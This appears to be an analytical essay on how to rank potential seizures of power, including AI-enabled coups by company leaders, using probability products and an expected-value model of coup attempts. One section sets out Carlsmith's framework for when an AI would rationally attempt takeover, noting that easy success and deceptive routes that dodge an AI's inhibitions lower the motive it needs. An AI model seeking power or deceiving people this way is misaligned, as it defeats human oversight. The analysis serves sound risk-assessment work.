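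The same assessment averages its ratings for the consequences of an attack because it takes severity to rise evenly from one level to the next. But the upper levels for loss of life start at 100, 1,000 and 10,000 deaths, and those for economic damage also rise tenfold at each step. The ratings therefore work like logarithms, with each step up the scale multiplying the harm by ten. Apart from rounding and the lowest levels, averaging the ratings for deaths and dollars ranks attacks much as multiplying the deaths by the dollars would.

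*Cyber Threat Metrics* (Mateski, Trevino and colleagues, 2012), a report from the US government laboratory Sandia National Laboratories, ranks attackers without arithmetic. It describes eight threat levels, each with a typical profile of commitment (such as intensity and stealth) and resources (such as knowledge and technical staff), and the analyst picks the profile that most resembles the attacker. This method doesn't need a true zero, but it relies on commitment and resources rising together. The top level has the highest value on every attribute and the bottom level has the lowest. An AI company leader with enormous means and hardly any motive matches none of the levels well, so the analyst would have to decide which mismatch matters less. This raises the original question of whether strong means can make up for weak motive, and there is no formula to show how the analyst answered it.

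Mateski and colleagues acknowledge that their eight levels leave out such mixtures. They compare the levels with a method from MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, that rates capability, intent and targeting separately and can describe an adversary with high capability and low intent. MITRE's method is the better starting point for ranking usurpers, because the hard cases are actors who rate high on one factor and low on another.

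### None, or only the least on the list

Before multiplying, an analyst should ask what the lowest rating on each factor means. If a 1 for opportunity means that the actor has no opening, the analyst should change it to 0, which makes the product 0 and eliminates the actor. If it means only that the actor has less opportunity than the others on the list, neither 1 nor 0 is safe to multiply by, and the analyst needs a quantity with a real zero, such as an estimated probability. If the lowest rating means that nobody has found any evidence, as will often happen with motive, it is better to enter a range and check whether the ranking changes between its two ends.

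An analyst can check whether P's 1 for opportunity means "none" by imagining a retired librarian added to the list. If the analyst would then give the librarian the 1 and raise P to a 2, P's 1 did not mean "none". Raising the score would also double P's product to 50, though nothing about P has changed.

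## The product rule as a chain of probabilities

The strongest case for multiplying starts from the probabilities of particular events rather than from scores, because multiplication requires a scale with a true zero, and probabilities have one.

### Capability times intent

Defence analysts have long said that threat equals capability times intent. Greenhough, in *The origin of threat assessment*, traces the formula to a 1958 paper by the political scientist J. David Singer, who wrote it as:

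threat perception = estimated capability × estimated intent

Singer was writing about Cold War disarmament. By this formula, a state would stop feeling threatened if its rival lost either the weapons or the intention to use them. Singer concentrated on the weapons and proposed that states hand them to the United Nations instead of dismantling them. The proposal did not catch on. Greenhough points out that the Cold War threat instead ended when the Soviet Union fell and the hostile intent disappeared.

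Singer's argument depends only on what happens when capability or intent is zero. It would support the minimum rule equally well, and it doesn't show that halving a rival's intent halves the threat. The formula also describes how threatened a state feels, which may differ from how likely its rival is to attack.

### From an opening to a seizure

A more defensible version multiplies three probabilities:

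P(seizure) = P(opening) × P(attempt, given an opening) × P(success, given an attempt in an opening)

Suppose the next ten years could go in 1,000 equally likely ways. In 200 of them, a general has an opening to seize power, such as a declared emergency. The general tries in 20 of those 200 and succeeds in 10 of the 20. The probability of an opening is 0.2, of an attempt given an opening 0.1, and of success given an attempt 0.5. Their product is 0.01, which matches the 10 seizures in 1,000.

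The product rule follows from the definition of conditional probability. The probability of an attempt given an opening is the probability of both divided by the probability of an opening, so multiplying it by the probability of an opening gives the probability of both. Multiplying that by the probability of success given both gives the probability that all three happen. If a seizure requires all three, this is the probability of a seizure. The formula is therefore an identity that holds for any actor, and it does not assume that the three events are independent.

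If the general could also seize power without an opening, the analyst has to add a second chain for decades that have none. Suppose the general makes an attempt in 16 of the 800 decades without an opening, and one of those attempts succeeds. The total is then 11 seizures in 1,000 decades.

An opening must also be something an analyst could recognise before the attempt, such as an emergency or a gap in oversight. If "opening" meant a situation in which nobody would stop the general, success would be almost certain by definition, and the only difficulty would be estimating the first probability.

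The textbook chapter *Social Complexity II* (Cioffi-Revilla, 2014) gives a rule for any outcome that needs several conditions. The analyst multiplies the probabilities of the conditions, using conditional probabilities if they occur in sequence. The result is lower than the probability of the least likely step, unless all the other steps are certain. This counts against the minimum rule, which would give the general a probability of 0.1, ten times too high. Averaging would give 0.27, which is neither the probability of the outcome nor that of any step.

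### Why three separate ratings are not enough

The three probabilities correspond only roughly to opportunity, motive and means. The chance of success depends on the opportunity as well as on the general's forces, and the chance of an attempt depends partly on whether the general expects to win. An analyst who rates each factor separately will often be estimating something other than the probabilities in the formula.

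Suppose the analyst judges motive by the chance that the general attempts a coup during the decade. That chance is 2%, because there are 20 attempts in 1,000 decades. But it is low partly because openings are rare. Multiplying it by the chance of an opening therefore counts that rarity twice and makes the product a fifth of its true value.

This can change the ranking because it need not shrink every actor's product equally. An example is the contrast between the general and a head of state who makes an attempt in 5% of decades, whether or not there is an opening, and who can win only if there is one.

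| | General | Head of state |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an opening | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Chance of an attempt at any time | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Chance of an attempt, given an opening | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Chance of success, given both | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Product using the chance of an attempt at any time | 0.002 | 0.005 |
| Product using the chance given an opening | 0.01 | 0.005 |

The general is twice as likely as the head of state to seize power, but the analyst who judged motive separately ranked the head of state first, even though every number used in the ranking was accurate.

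Ratings on a scale from 1 to 5 are even further from the probabilities that the formula multiplies. Rewriting a 4 for motive as 0.8 makes it look like a probability. But a probability of 0.8 would mean that the general makes an attempt in eight out of ten openings, which few analysts who gave a 4 would have meant.

### Opportunity and willingness

The political scientists Benjamin Most and Harvey Starr made a similar argument about war, which they analysed in terms of opportunity and willingness. Opportunity here covers means as well as openings. A state won't fight if it cannot reach its enemy, however hostile it is, or if it could attack but doesn't want to.

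Cioffi-Revilla and Starr (1995), in *Opportunity, Willingness and Political Uncertainty*, put the idea in terms of probability. They treat opportunity and willingness as necessary conditions for political behaviour in general, each of which can be met in several interchangeable ways. Goertz and Mahoney (2004), in *Two-Level Theories and Fuzzy Sets*, call this a two-level theory, with the necessary conditions on the top level and the alternative ways of meeting them below. One of their examples, taken from Cioffi-Revilla, is the American nuclear deterrent. The United States must be able to strike back after an attack, but it can do so from the air, land or submarines, so an enemy who destroyed two of the three would still face retaliation.

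Having several routes to a condition raises its probability. If the routes are independent and have probabilities q1, q2 and so on up to qm, the chance that at least one is available is:

1 − (1−q1) × (1−q2) × … × (1−qm)

Suppose seizing power requires three independent conditions, each with a single route that is available 30% of the time. The chance of meeting all three is 2.7%. If each condition has three such routes, independent of one another, the chance of meeting each condition rises to about 66%, and the chance of meeting all three rises to about 28%, about ten times as high.

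The product rule allows an actor to make up for a weakness within a factor. For example, a company leader without an army might hack a military's systems or find an allied general. Averaging the chances of such alternatives is wrong because adding a second option can lower the result. If hacking has a 0.6 chance of working and the alliance has a 0.1 chance, the average is 0.35, which is lower than the chance from hacking alone. The chance that at least one works is 0.64 if the two are independent.

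Siverson and Starr (1990), in *Opportunity, willingness, and the diffusion of war*, studied how wars spread between 1816 and 1965, using borders with warring states as a sign of opportunity and alliances with them as a sign of willingness. The probability that a war would spread to a state at peace rose substantially with each, and especially with both. This fits the product rule, but an additive rule would also put the highest risk where both are present, so the finding is better evidence that both conditions matter than that they multiply.

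### Ranking by capability alone

Intentions are hard to observe, but Gartzke's *War Is in the Error Term* (1999) explains why ranking actors by capability alone fails for war. War is costly, so a state needs some reason to fight besides being able to. If all states had the same motives, those with similar power should behave alike, but they don't.

In *The Danger of False Peril*, an article for military officers on how to avoid exaggerating threats, Stigler (2016) calls the possibility that a rival will hold back "half the threat equation". Stigler's main example is the Cuban Missile Crisis, a confrontation over Soviet missiles that would have made the United States somewhat more vulnerable. President Kennedy put the chance of war at between one in three and even. The Soviet Union then had 3,322 nuclear warheads. By 1986 it had about 45,000. Measured by warheads alone, the danger had grown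 more than tenfold, yet the Soviet Union had not attacked.

Stigler writes with a deliberate bias against alarm, to balance a literature that mostly favours confrontation. The world may have avoided nuclear war by luck, so its absence doesn't show that one was unlikely. Still, the example shows that a count of weapons can be a very poor predictor of their use when the owner has strong reasons not to use them.

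Including motive requires a way to judge it. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Yarhi-Milo, 2013) uses more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports to examine how American officials under Presidents Carter and Reagan judged Soviet intentions, and how British officials judged those of Nazi Germany. Intelligence agencies predicted an adversary's intentions mainly from data on its weapons. Political leaders paid more attention to vivid information, such as their impressions from meeting the other side's leaders. The book does not try to establish who was right.

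An analyst who infers intent from the size of an arsenal, as the agencies tended to, and then multiplies intent by capability counts the arsenal twice. An actor with twice the weapons could then look four times as threatening. Personal impressions are separate evidence, but they can mislead because someone plotting to seize power can still be likeable.

Yarhi-Milo discusses a stricter approach from international relations theory, in which observers ignore talk that requires no sacrifice and look for actions that do, or that limit the actor's later choices. An action that requires no sacrifice is weak evidence of intentions, because someone with bad intentions could take it just as easily. By this standard, a chief executive gives almost no evidence about motive by saying in interviews that nobody should rule the world, and somewhat more by irrevocably handing control of the company to an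 independent board.

### Errors in the smallest number

The product is so sensitive to very low scores that an error in one can change who ranks first, and even with good evidence an estimate of motive can easily be several times too high or too low. Suppose a company leader has a 0.5 chance of an opening, a 0.01 chance of making an attempt if there is an opening, and a 0.8 chance of success if they try. The product is 0.004, less than half the general's 0.01. If the chance of an attempt should have been 0.05, the correct product is 0.02, twice the general's.

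The leader's equal-weight average would rise only from 0.437 to 0.450, and both values are well above the general's 0.267.

The product should be this sensitive. If nothing else changes, a leader who is five times as likely to make an attempt is five times as likely to seize power. The average looks steadier only because the uncertain number barely affects it. But this sensitivity means that whether the leader ranks above the general depends on a guess about someone's private wishes.

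A better way to make that guess is to average the possible values, weighted by their probabilities, instead of entering the most likely one. Suppose the analyst is 90% sure that the leader has only a 0.01 chance of making an attempt, but thinks there is a 10% chance that the leader is hiding an ambition to rule and would make an attempt in half of all openings. The overall chance of an attempt is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.059. If the other two probabilities are the same whether or not the leader is hiding this ambition, the product is about 0.024, and the leader moves ahead of the general. Most of that product comes from the unlikely case of concealed ambition, which the analyst would have left out by entering 0.01.

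### The multiple-stage fallacy

Some critics object to multiplying a list of probabilities at all. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver named six stages Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination, gave him at best a 50% chance at each, and put his overall chance at 2%. By the following March, Trump had passed four. Silver's numbers for the remaining two implied a 25% chance of the nomination, but prediction markets had it at about 75%, and Trump went on to win.

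The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this kind of reasoning the multiple-stage fallacy. Yudkowsky, in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, describes three mistakes that tend to go with it:

- People estimate each stage as things look today, when they should imagine a world in which all the earlier stages have already happened. A candidate who has won the early contests is stronger than anyone expected, so the later ones should look easier.
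- They treat a stage as compulsory when there may be a way round it.
- They avoid numbers as high as 90%, so a long enough list of stages makes almost anything look improbable.

Scientific American's *Are Statistics Still Useful in Politics?* also argues that Silver erred by not allowing for dependence between the stages. A wiki version of Yudkowsky's argument, *multiple stage fallacy*, adds that the sixth stage turned out to be optional. Trump collected so many delegates in the fifth stage that the convention fight Silver had listed as the sixth never took place.

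Yudkowsky advises against ever using the method, and cites as an especially bad example the blogger Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that doctors could one day revive people frozen after death. Kaufman (2016) replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* that each of the probabilities was already conditional on the earlier steps going right. He granted that this is hard to do well, because it means imagining that several surprising things have happened and fully absorbing what they would imply. But companies commonly use the method to estimate how many people will become customers. They estimate the share who get through each step, which Kaufman says works much better than guessing the total.

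Kaufman is right that the mistakes are in the inputs, not the multiplication. The business example is less reassuring, though, because a company can count how many visitors get through each step, while nobody has such counts for AI-enabled seizures of power.

The worst danger in a ranking is splitting one actor's path into more stages than another's. A general's coup looks like it has few stages, while a company leader has to build secret loyalties into AI systems, get them past inspection, see them installed in military hardware and then overcome any remaining resistance. If each of those four stages has a 50% chance, the leader has a 6% chance of success. But if the systems got past inspection, the inspectors would probably be much less skilled than the leader, and the later stages would be more likely to succeed too. If the four probabilities are instead 50%, 80%, 90% and 90%, the leader's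 chance of success is 32%.

Stigler relies on a long chain of this kind to argue that terrorists are very unlikely to build a nuclear bomb. The political scientist John Mueller counted 20 steps, and failure at any one would defeat the project. If each step has a 50% chance of success, the project has about one chance in a million, but if each has a 90% chance, the project has a 12% chance. Counting the steps therefore proves little without a good estimate of the probability of each.

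The forum post *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* warns of the opposite mistake, in which a long list of alternative routes makes an event look too likely. Ten independent routes with a 10% chance each give a 65% chance that at least one works. If all ten depend on the same undetected software flaw, the chance may be only 10%. An analyst can guard against both mistakes by also estimating the overall chance of success directly and investigating any difference between the two figures.

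### When the actor chooses the moment

A more difficult objection comes from security analysis, which often uses the formula Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence. Threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability the probability that it succeeds, and consequence the damage. In *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”* (2008), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox criticised American methods that used this formula to decide which infrastructure to protect from terrorists.

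One of Cox's complaints is that the formula ignores correlations among its terms. Suppose an officer commands the capital's garrison in half of all weeks, and the presidential guard is away in half of all weeks. Multiplying these fractions suggests that the officer has troops and a clear path in a quarter of weeks. But if the officer's weeks in command always fall when the guard is away, the true figure is half, and if they never do, it is zero. So two officers with identical ratings could be the most and the least dangerous people on the list. Conditional probabilities solve this problem, because the analyst then estimates how often the guard is away when this officer is in command.

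They help less with Cox's other main point, that terrorists decide whether and where to strike partly based on how vulnerable the targets are and how much damage an attack would do. The threat term therefore depends on the vulnerability and consequence terms, and an expert who assigns it a number directly may get it badly wrong.

Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, apply the criticism to a version of the formula that already uses a conditional probability, the chance that an attack succeeds "given that it occurs". They imagine an attacker whose chance of success changes from day to day and who strikes only when it reaches some minimum. A more patient attacker sets a higher minimum, and so waits longer and succeeds more often. The chance of success given an attempt therefore depends on patience as well as strength. If two generals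 had equal forces, but one would move at even odds and the other would wait for 90%, an analyst who looked only at their forces would wrongly give both the same chance of success.

Attackers may also learn things that the analyst doesn't know. In another of Brown and Cox's examples, an attacker can carry out only one of two plans. Everybody agrees that plan A has a 30% chance of working and plan B 60%, so the defender expects B. But suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B would work. There is a 40% chance that it wouldn't, in which case the attacker turns to A. The probability that the attacker chooses A has gone from 0 to 0.4, although the defender's information is the same. An officer who quietly sounds out other commanders before deciding on a coup is in a similar position, and an outside analyst won't hear their answers.

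The ranking itself can affect the outcome. Brown and Cox describe an attacker who reads the defender's list of five possible attacks, ordered from most to least likely, and picks the middle one, because the defender may be ready for those at the top and those at the bottom may be too unlikely to succeed. If a government concentrated its oversight on the top few names in a ranking of potential usurpers, the people in the middle would have more opportunity than they had when the analyst scored them.

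Barry Ezell, a risk analyst who had defended the formula with several colleagues, answered that intelligence analysts obviously consider what terrorists know. Brown and Cox replied in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011) that analysts can't consider knowledge they don't have, and that competent ones should stop using the formula.

That conclusion goes too far for ranking actors. The probability of a seizure still equals the product of the three conditional probabilities, however the actor decides. But Brown and Cox do undermine the practice of estimating the terms separately, or changing one and assuming that the others stay the same. Suppose a government halves a general's chance of success by stationing a second force near the capital. The risk might fall to almost nothing if the general no longer thinks an attempt is worthwhile, or hardly fall at all if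 the general has another plan that is nearly as good. AI could make the terms even more dependent on each other, since an actor with strong enough systems may be able to create an opportunity.

Cox suggests modelling the attacker's decision instead. For each defence, the analyst works out the attacker's best response, then recommends the defence for which that response does the least damage. Someone ranking potential usurpers could borrow the first step. They would work out what each actor would do given a particular opening and chance of winning, instead of giving the actor a fixed score for motive.

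## How strong means lower the motive an attempt needs

A simple model of that decision compares what an actor expects from trying to seize power with what they expect from leaving things as they are. The actor tries when

p·G − (1−p)·L − c > 0

Here p is the chance that the attempt succeeds, G is how much better off the actor would be in power than under the status quo, and L is how much worse off they would be after failing. The last term, c, is the moral or personal harm the actor suffers from trying, such as guilt or the loss of friends, whether or not the attempt succeeds. G, L and c are all measured in the same units, by how much the actor cares about each.

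Means and opportunity both raise p. Motive, defined as the wish for power minus moral reluctance and fear of failing, combines the model's other three terms. It is hard to score on its own because fear of failing depends on how likely failure is, so an actor's net motive changes with their means even if their character doesn't.

Rearranging the formula gives the smallest gain that makes an attempt worthwhile:

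G* = ((1−p)·L + c) / p

With L = 10 and c = 1, the required gain falls steeply as the odds improve.

| Chance of success (p) | Gain needed (G*) |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 12 |
| 0.9 | about 2.2 |
| 0.99 | about 1.1 |

An actor with a one in ten chance of success must want power 45 times as much as an actor with a nine in ten chance. Strong means therefore make up for weak ambition, but only to a point, because better odds reduce the expected loss from failure but not c, which the actor bears even if the attempt succeeds. If success were certain, the required gain would still be c, which is 1 here. If c were 50, the required gain would be 110 at even odds and still about 51 at p = 0.99. Somebody who wants nothing from power stays out at any p, and so does somebody whose scruples outweigh any gain.

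The approach comes from the economics of crime. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, treated offenders as ordinary people who break the law when they expect to gain more from it than from staying honest, after allowing for the chance of punishment. *Prospective Impact of Expected Coup Outcomes on Coup Attempts*, a set of slides on coup research, uses nearly the same formula as the one above, on the grounds that no plotters would stage a coup without some assurance of success. It includes a benefit and a cost of failure but no separate cost of trying, c. Without c, the required gain at p = 0.99 would be about 0.1 instead of 1.1, and it would fall to zero as success became certain, so almost anyone with strong enough means would be a danger.

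In the model, p should be the actor's chance of keeping power long enough to enjoy it. Powell and Thyne, who maintain a dataset of coups since 1950, count a coup as successful if the plotters or their agents hold power for at least seven days, but a plotter presumably hopes for longer. *Overstaying Their Welcome* (Grothe and Vaughan, 2026), a report from the democracy watchdog Freedom House, recounts how President Alpha Condé of Guinea used a new constitution to win a third term in October 2020, but the army removed him the next year.

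### Carlsmith's framework for AI systems

In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith works out a more detailed version of this decision for AI systems, setting out what it would take for an AI to rationally try to take over the world. The AI would need the agency to make plans, act on them and stick to them, and takeover would have to be among the plans it considers. Its goals would have to concern outcomes in the world, over a period long enough for it to take power and then use it. And its incentives would have to favour takeover over the best alternative.

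Carlsmith breaks the incentives into five factors:

- how satisfied the system is with its best alternative to takeover
- how much it values the result of a successful takeover (ambition)
- how much it dislikes what it would have to do along the way (inhibition)
- how likely it thinks success is
- how much it dislikes failing

In Carlsmith's terms, G is the value of success minus satisfaction with the alternative, L is that satisfaction minus the value of failure, and c is inhibition. Carlsmith counts inhibition only along the paths that succeed, whereas c applies whether or not the attempt succeeds. Using Carlsmith's approach would lower the required gain at even odds from 12 to 11, but the floor would still be c.

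Carlsmith's main target is the classic argument that advanced AI would seek power by default. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) states the argument's central premise, instrumental convergence, as the claim that agents with most possible final goals would tend to seek power, at least if they choose sensible means to their ends. But having some reason to take over is far from enough to make an AI try. Carlsmith argues that the classic argument reaches its conclusion by assuming that the AI could take over very easily, and in many different ways.

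In the model, ease and variety lower the required motive in different ways. If success is nearly certain, the AI can ignore L. If it has many routes to choose from, it can look for one that doesn't offend its inhibitions, such as deceiving people in a way it doesn't count as lying. Finding one pushes c towards zero. With p near 1 and c near 0, the required gain is close to zero, so even very weak ambition is enough.

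Even a small risk of failure can stop strong means from making up for a weak motive. The philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined an AI that is told to make at least one paperclip and takes over the world so that it can keep checking that it has. Carlsmith answers that even a 1% risk of ending up shut down, with the paperclip destroyed, would make the plan less appealing. Even if the AI had no inhibitions, taking over would have to make it about 1 percentage point more confident that the paperclip exists, and an AI that has just made one is probably more than 99% sure already.

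In a follow-up essay, *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?* (2025), Carlsmith finds it disturbingly plausible that the first superintelligent AI could take over this easily if progress is very fast. This is not certain, because somewhat weaker systems would already exist and people could use them for defence. Rivals with systems almost as good could likewise defend against a company leader who tried to seize power.

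### What carries over to people

The incentives carry over almost unchanged, and Carlsmith explains them with a human example. An employee could hack her company's payment system and steal $10 million, with a 50-50 chance of getting away with it. She has to weigh her present job and salary against a life on the run with the money, her dislike of lying and stealing, and the prospect of the police catching her. Society influences several of these factors at once by making theft difficult, which lowers p, and by teaching children that theft is wrong, which raises c.

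Carlsmith's point about what is actually on offer also applies to people. Somebody who would accept a flourishing kingdom may not want one they must first destroy with nuclear weapons. A general who could win only by shelling the capital has a smaller G than their desire for power would suggest. Partners reduce G further, because they have their own aims and want a share. An obedient AI workforce wouldn't ask for a share, so it could raise G as well as p.

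The conditions on agency and goals are much less useful for ranking people. An AI system may or may not make long-term plans and follow them through, but anybody who has risen to run a company, an army or a country can do so. Whether somebody considers a takeover at all does help to distinguish people, since plenty of capable people never do. Carlsmith distinguishes somebody fetching coffee, who doesn't think of conquering the world and would reject the idea anyway, from a sociopath to whom it has never occurred to rob an elderly neighbour. An officer like the sociopath might be harmless for years and then become dangerous after one conversation with a plotter.

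Inhibition works differently in people too. Developers can try to train inhibitions into an AI, and Carlsmith thinks even fairly imprecise training might be enough in some cases. A government can choose and educate its generals, but it can't retrain one who has begun to waver. Carlsmith concentrates on AIs that would want power as a means to some other goal, but a person may also want it simply because they enjoy ruling. An analyst who asks only what a head of state would *do* with more power could therefore miss a large G.

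### Do people calculate like this?

People don't decide by calculating expected values, and experiments routinely contradict the standard theory of how they should weigh risks. The model can account for some of this by adjusting L, which is large for somebody with an outsized dread of prison and small for somebody who loves a gamble. But it still requires that better odds make an attempt more likely, other things equal.

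The evidence that strong means lower the motive an attempt needs is mixed. Many rulers divide their armed forces by setting up a presidential guard or militia outside the military chain of command, which researchers call counterbalancing. De Bruin (2018), in *Preventing Coups d'état*, used data on security forces across countries and sixteen case studies, and found that counterbalancing makes coups less likely to succeed. But counterbalancing is not associated with fewer attempts, and creating a new force raises the odds of an attempt in the following year. On a simple reading of the model, the lower chance of success should have deterred some plotters.

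One reason, De Bruin suggests in Hamilton College's 2020 interview *How to Prevent Coups D'Etat*, is that the new force can cause resentment and anger in the regular army. Suppose an officer with G = 12, L = 10 and c = 1 is indifferent between attempting a coup and staying in barracks at even odds, and a new guard cuts the chance of success to 0.4. The officer should now stay in barracks. But if resentment of the guard makes the status quo worse for the officer by more than 2.2 units, G rises and L falls by that amount, and the attempt becomes worthwhile despite the lower odds.

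By contrast, Powell (2012), in *Determinants of the Attempting and Outcome of Coups d'état*, found that counterbalancing deters coups, using a global sample from 1961 to 2000. Giving the army generous resources also deters them. Powell expected better-resourced soldiers to be less willing to attempt a coup (weaker motive) but more likely to succeed if they did (stronger means).

The model can accommodate both De Bruin's finding and Powell's, which is a weakness as well as a strength, because almost any result will fit if an analyst can adjust G after seeing what happened. It is more useful as a list of things to estimate beforehand. For example, anyone who proposes a second force near the capital should ask whether it will anger officers and how it will change their chances of success.

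### Powerful people who pass up the chance

Presidents who reach a term limit face a decision close to the one in the model, although staying past the limit is milder than most seizures of power. *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion* covers 234 incumbents in 106 countries since 2000. About a third of those who reached the end of their term tried to stay, and about two-thirds of those who tried succeeded.

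The places where attempts happen suggest that many presidents who left office had worse odds than those who tried to stay, so fewer turned down good odds than it first appears. When the strongest democracies are excluded, the share who tried rises to about half. Grothe and Vaughan find that over 85% of presidents seeking to prolong their time in office govern countries that Freedom House rates Not Free, and the rest govern countries it rates Partly Free. Presidents of free countries may try less often because they face stronger courts, parties and protesters (a lower p) or because they believe more firmly in leaving on time (a higher c), and counting attempts can't separate the two explanations.

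None of the presidents' attempts since 2000 ignored the constitution outright, and about two-thirds involved trying to amend it. A president who would never send tanks into the streets may be willing to call a referendum, much as Carlsmith's AI looks for a route that its inhibitions don't block. Failing by a legal route also tends to do a president less harm. If the chance of success is two-thirds, reducing L from 10 to 2 lowers the required gain from 6.5 to 2.5, so a much less ambitious president would try. Failure can still be serious, though. When President Manuel Zelaya of Honduras tried to hold a referendum on abolishing term limits in 2009, the army arrested and exiled him.

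Some people hold back because their c is high. De Bruin told Hamilton College that the American military has internalised the norm of not interfering in politics in such a direct way. If that is right, an American general with excellent odds of success may still be a small risk.

Other actors are comfortable where they are. A commenter under Carlsmith's 2024 post quotes the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who says a billion dollars would help him pursue his ends, but he is unlikely to try to make it because of the time it would take and the probability of failure. In the model, a comfortable actor has less to gain from an attempt and more to lose. The undecided officer started with G = 12 and L = 10. A promotion worth 5 units cuts G to 7 and raises L to 15, which raises the lowest chance of success at which the officer would try from 50% to about 73%.

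This may help explain why senior officers don't lead every coup. *Coup leaders* (Eschenauer-Engler and Herre, 2023) identifies who led 474 coups between 1950 and 2020. Senior officers were the largest group, but mid-ranking and junior soldiers led a substantial share. A captain commands fewer troops than a general but usually has a less comfortable position to lose. Because there are far more captains than generals, any one general may still be more likely to lead a coup than any one captain.

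An AI company's leader is already rich and influential, so they would seem to have a lot to lose and less to gain from trying to seize power. This supports a low motive score, but better odds of success can outweigh it.

### Mistaken beliefs about success

Actors decide whether to make an attempt using their own estimate of p, which can be wrong. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, a global registry, lists 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies between 1945 and early 2026. Excluding the conspiracies, about 54% of attempts succeeded. With L = 10 and c = 1, a plotter who knew those odds would need a gain of more than 10, so would have to want power slightly more than they feared the consequences of failing. Perhaps many did, and perhaps many others greatly overestimated their chances.

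An analyst therefore needs two values of p, the actor's estimate to predict the attempt and the best available estimate to predict the outcome. Suppose a colonel and a general would each gain 5 from power. The colonel believes the odds of success are 90% when they are really 20%, and so tries and probably fails. The general does nothing, because the odds are really 90% but the general believes they are only 50%. Strong means lower the motive an attempt needs only if the actor knows how strong those means are. A company leader could badly overestimate or underestimate the odds of an AI-enabled coup, because there are no past cases to learn from.

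### Why history has so few takeovers

Matthew Barnett, commenting on Carlsmith's 2024 post, argued that the case for AI takeover proves too much. Barnett imagined an AI that could lawfully sell its labour, grow rich and buy as many paperclips as it likes. Violence would use up resources, provoke resistance and risk a permanent shutdown. If living among powerful agents with different values were enough to make them attack, Barnett wrote, "we would have observed way more violent takeover attempts" than have occurred.

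Another commenter replied that Barnett was only disputing how easy takeover would be. Barnett disagreed, because a takeover can be easy and still not worth doing. As takeover gets easier, its advantage over compromise may also shrink.

Barnett is right that a general incentive doesn't predict an attempt. G is the gain over the actor's best alternative, and trade and ordinary politics are often good alternatives. The Cline Center counts 1,161 coups, attempts and conspiracies, or about 14 a year worldwide, which is very few compared with the number of people who have held high rank. Carlsmith conceded that the discussion of instrumental convergence was among the weakest parts of his earlier report on AI power-seeking.

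However, the historical record is weak reassurance about AI-enabled coups, because it mostly concerns people who needed soldiers and officials who could refuse, so their p was well below 1. Under the model, such people would make few attempts even if they had no scruples. Attempts have been common where trying was fairly safe. For example, outside the strongest democracies, about half of presidents who reached the end of their term tried to stay in office. Lawful wealth is also a poor substitute for someone who specifically wants to rule, because it can't lawfully buy a government that nobody can vote out.

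### A trade-off with a veto at its edge

The condition for an attempt can also take the form of a product:

p × (G + L) > L + c

For an actor whose G is larger than c, a high enough p below 1 always makes an attempt worthwhile, so better odds can make up for weaker ambition. An actor whose G is no larger than c would need a p of 1 or more just to break even, so no amount of computing power or armed force can make an attempt worthwhile.

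Nobody knows a real person's G, but an analyst can assign probabilities to several values. Suppose there is a 60% chance that a company leader would gain nothing from ruling, a 25% chance that G is 2, a 10% chance that it is 5 and a 5% chance that it is 20. L is still 10 and c is still 1, and the leader has an opportunity and judges the odds correctly.

| Chance of success | Gain needed | Chance of an attempt | Chance of a seizure |
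|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 12 | 5% | 2.5% |
| 0.9 | about 2.2 | 15% | 13.5% |
| 0.99 | about 1.1 | 40% | 39.6% |

Between the second row and the last, the chance of success roughly doubles, but the chance of a seizure rises about sixteenfold because leaders with modest ambitions also make attempts when the odds are better. An analyst who had fixed the chance of an attempt at 5% would have put the chance of a seizure in the last row at about 5% instead of 40%.

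The risk can't rise above 40% in this example, because 60 of the 100 possible leaders want nothing from ruling. A cut-off on motive makes sense for them and for anyone whose scruples outweigh the gain, but not for a leader who holds back only because an attempt would probably fail. Until the odds improve, that leader may look the same from the outside as one who holds back on principle.

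## How means can create openings and motives

If a leader holds back from seizing power only because an attempt would probably fail, better AI would increase their means and also make them more likely to try. It might also create an opportunity that didn't exist before. An analyst who has scored the three factors separately may update the score for means and forget to update those for motive and opportunity. Neither averaging nor multiplying the scores would reveal the mistake, because both methods take the three scores as given.

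### Scores that rise and fall together

Suppose there is an even chance that a company will pull far ahead of its rivals. Its leader scores 0.9 for both means and opportunity if it does, and 0.1 for both if it doesn't. The product of the two scores is then either 0.81 or 0.01, which averages 0.41. Averaging each factor first gives 0.5 for both, and multiplying those averages gives only 0.25.

The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the *covariance*, a measure of how much two quantities vary together. Here both factors are always either 0.4 above their averages or 0.4 below them, so the covariance is 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.16.

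| How means and opportunity move | Product of the averages | True average product |
|---|---|---|
| Together | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| Independently | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| In opposite directions | 0.25 | 0.09 |

If motive rose and fell with means and opportunity, the average product of all three would be 0.365, nearly three times the 0.125 from multiplying three scores of 0.5.

This can change who ranks first. A general who scores a steady 0.6 for both means and opportunity has a product of 0.36, which is above 0.25 but below 0.41. Averaging the scores instead puts the general ahead by 0.6 to 0.5 in every row of the table, because the average of a sum is the same whether or not its parts move together.

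To allow for this, an analyst can describe a few possible futures, multiply the scores within each one, and then average the results, weighted by how likely each future is. For the company leader who might be hiding an ambition to rule, the earlier estimate of about 0.024 assumed a 0.5 chance of an opening whether or not the leader had that ambition. If an ambitious leader would work to create an opening, raising its chance to 0.9, the estimate becomes about 0.04.

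### Means that make their own opening

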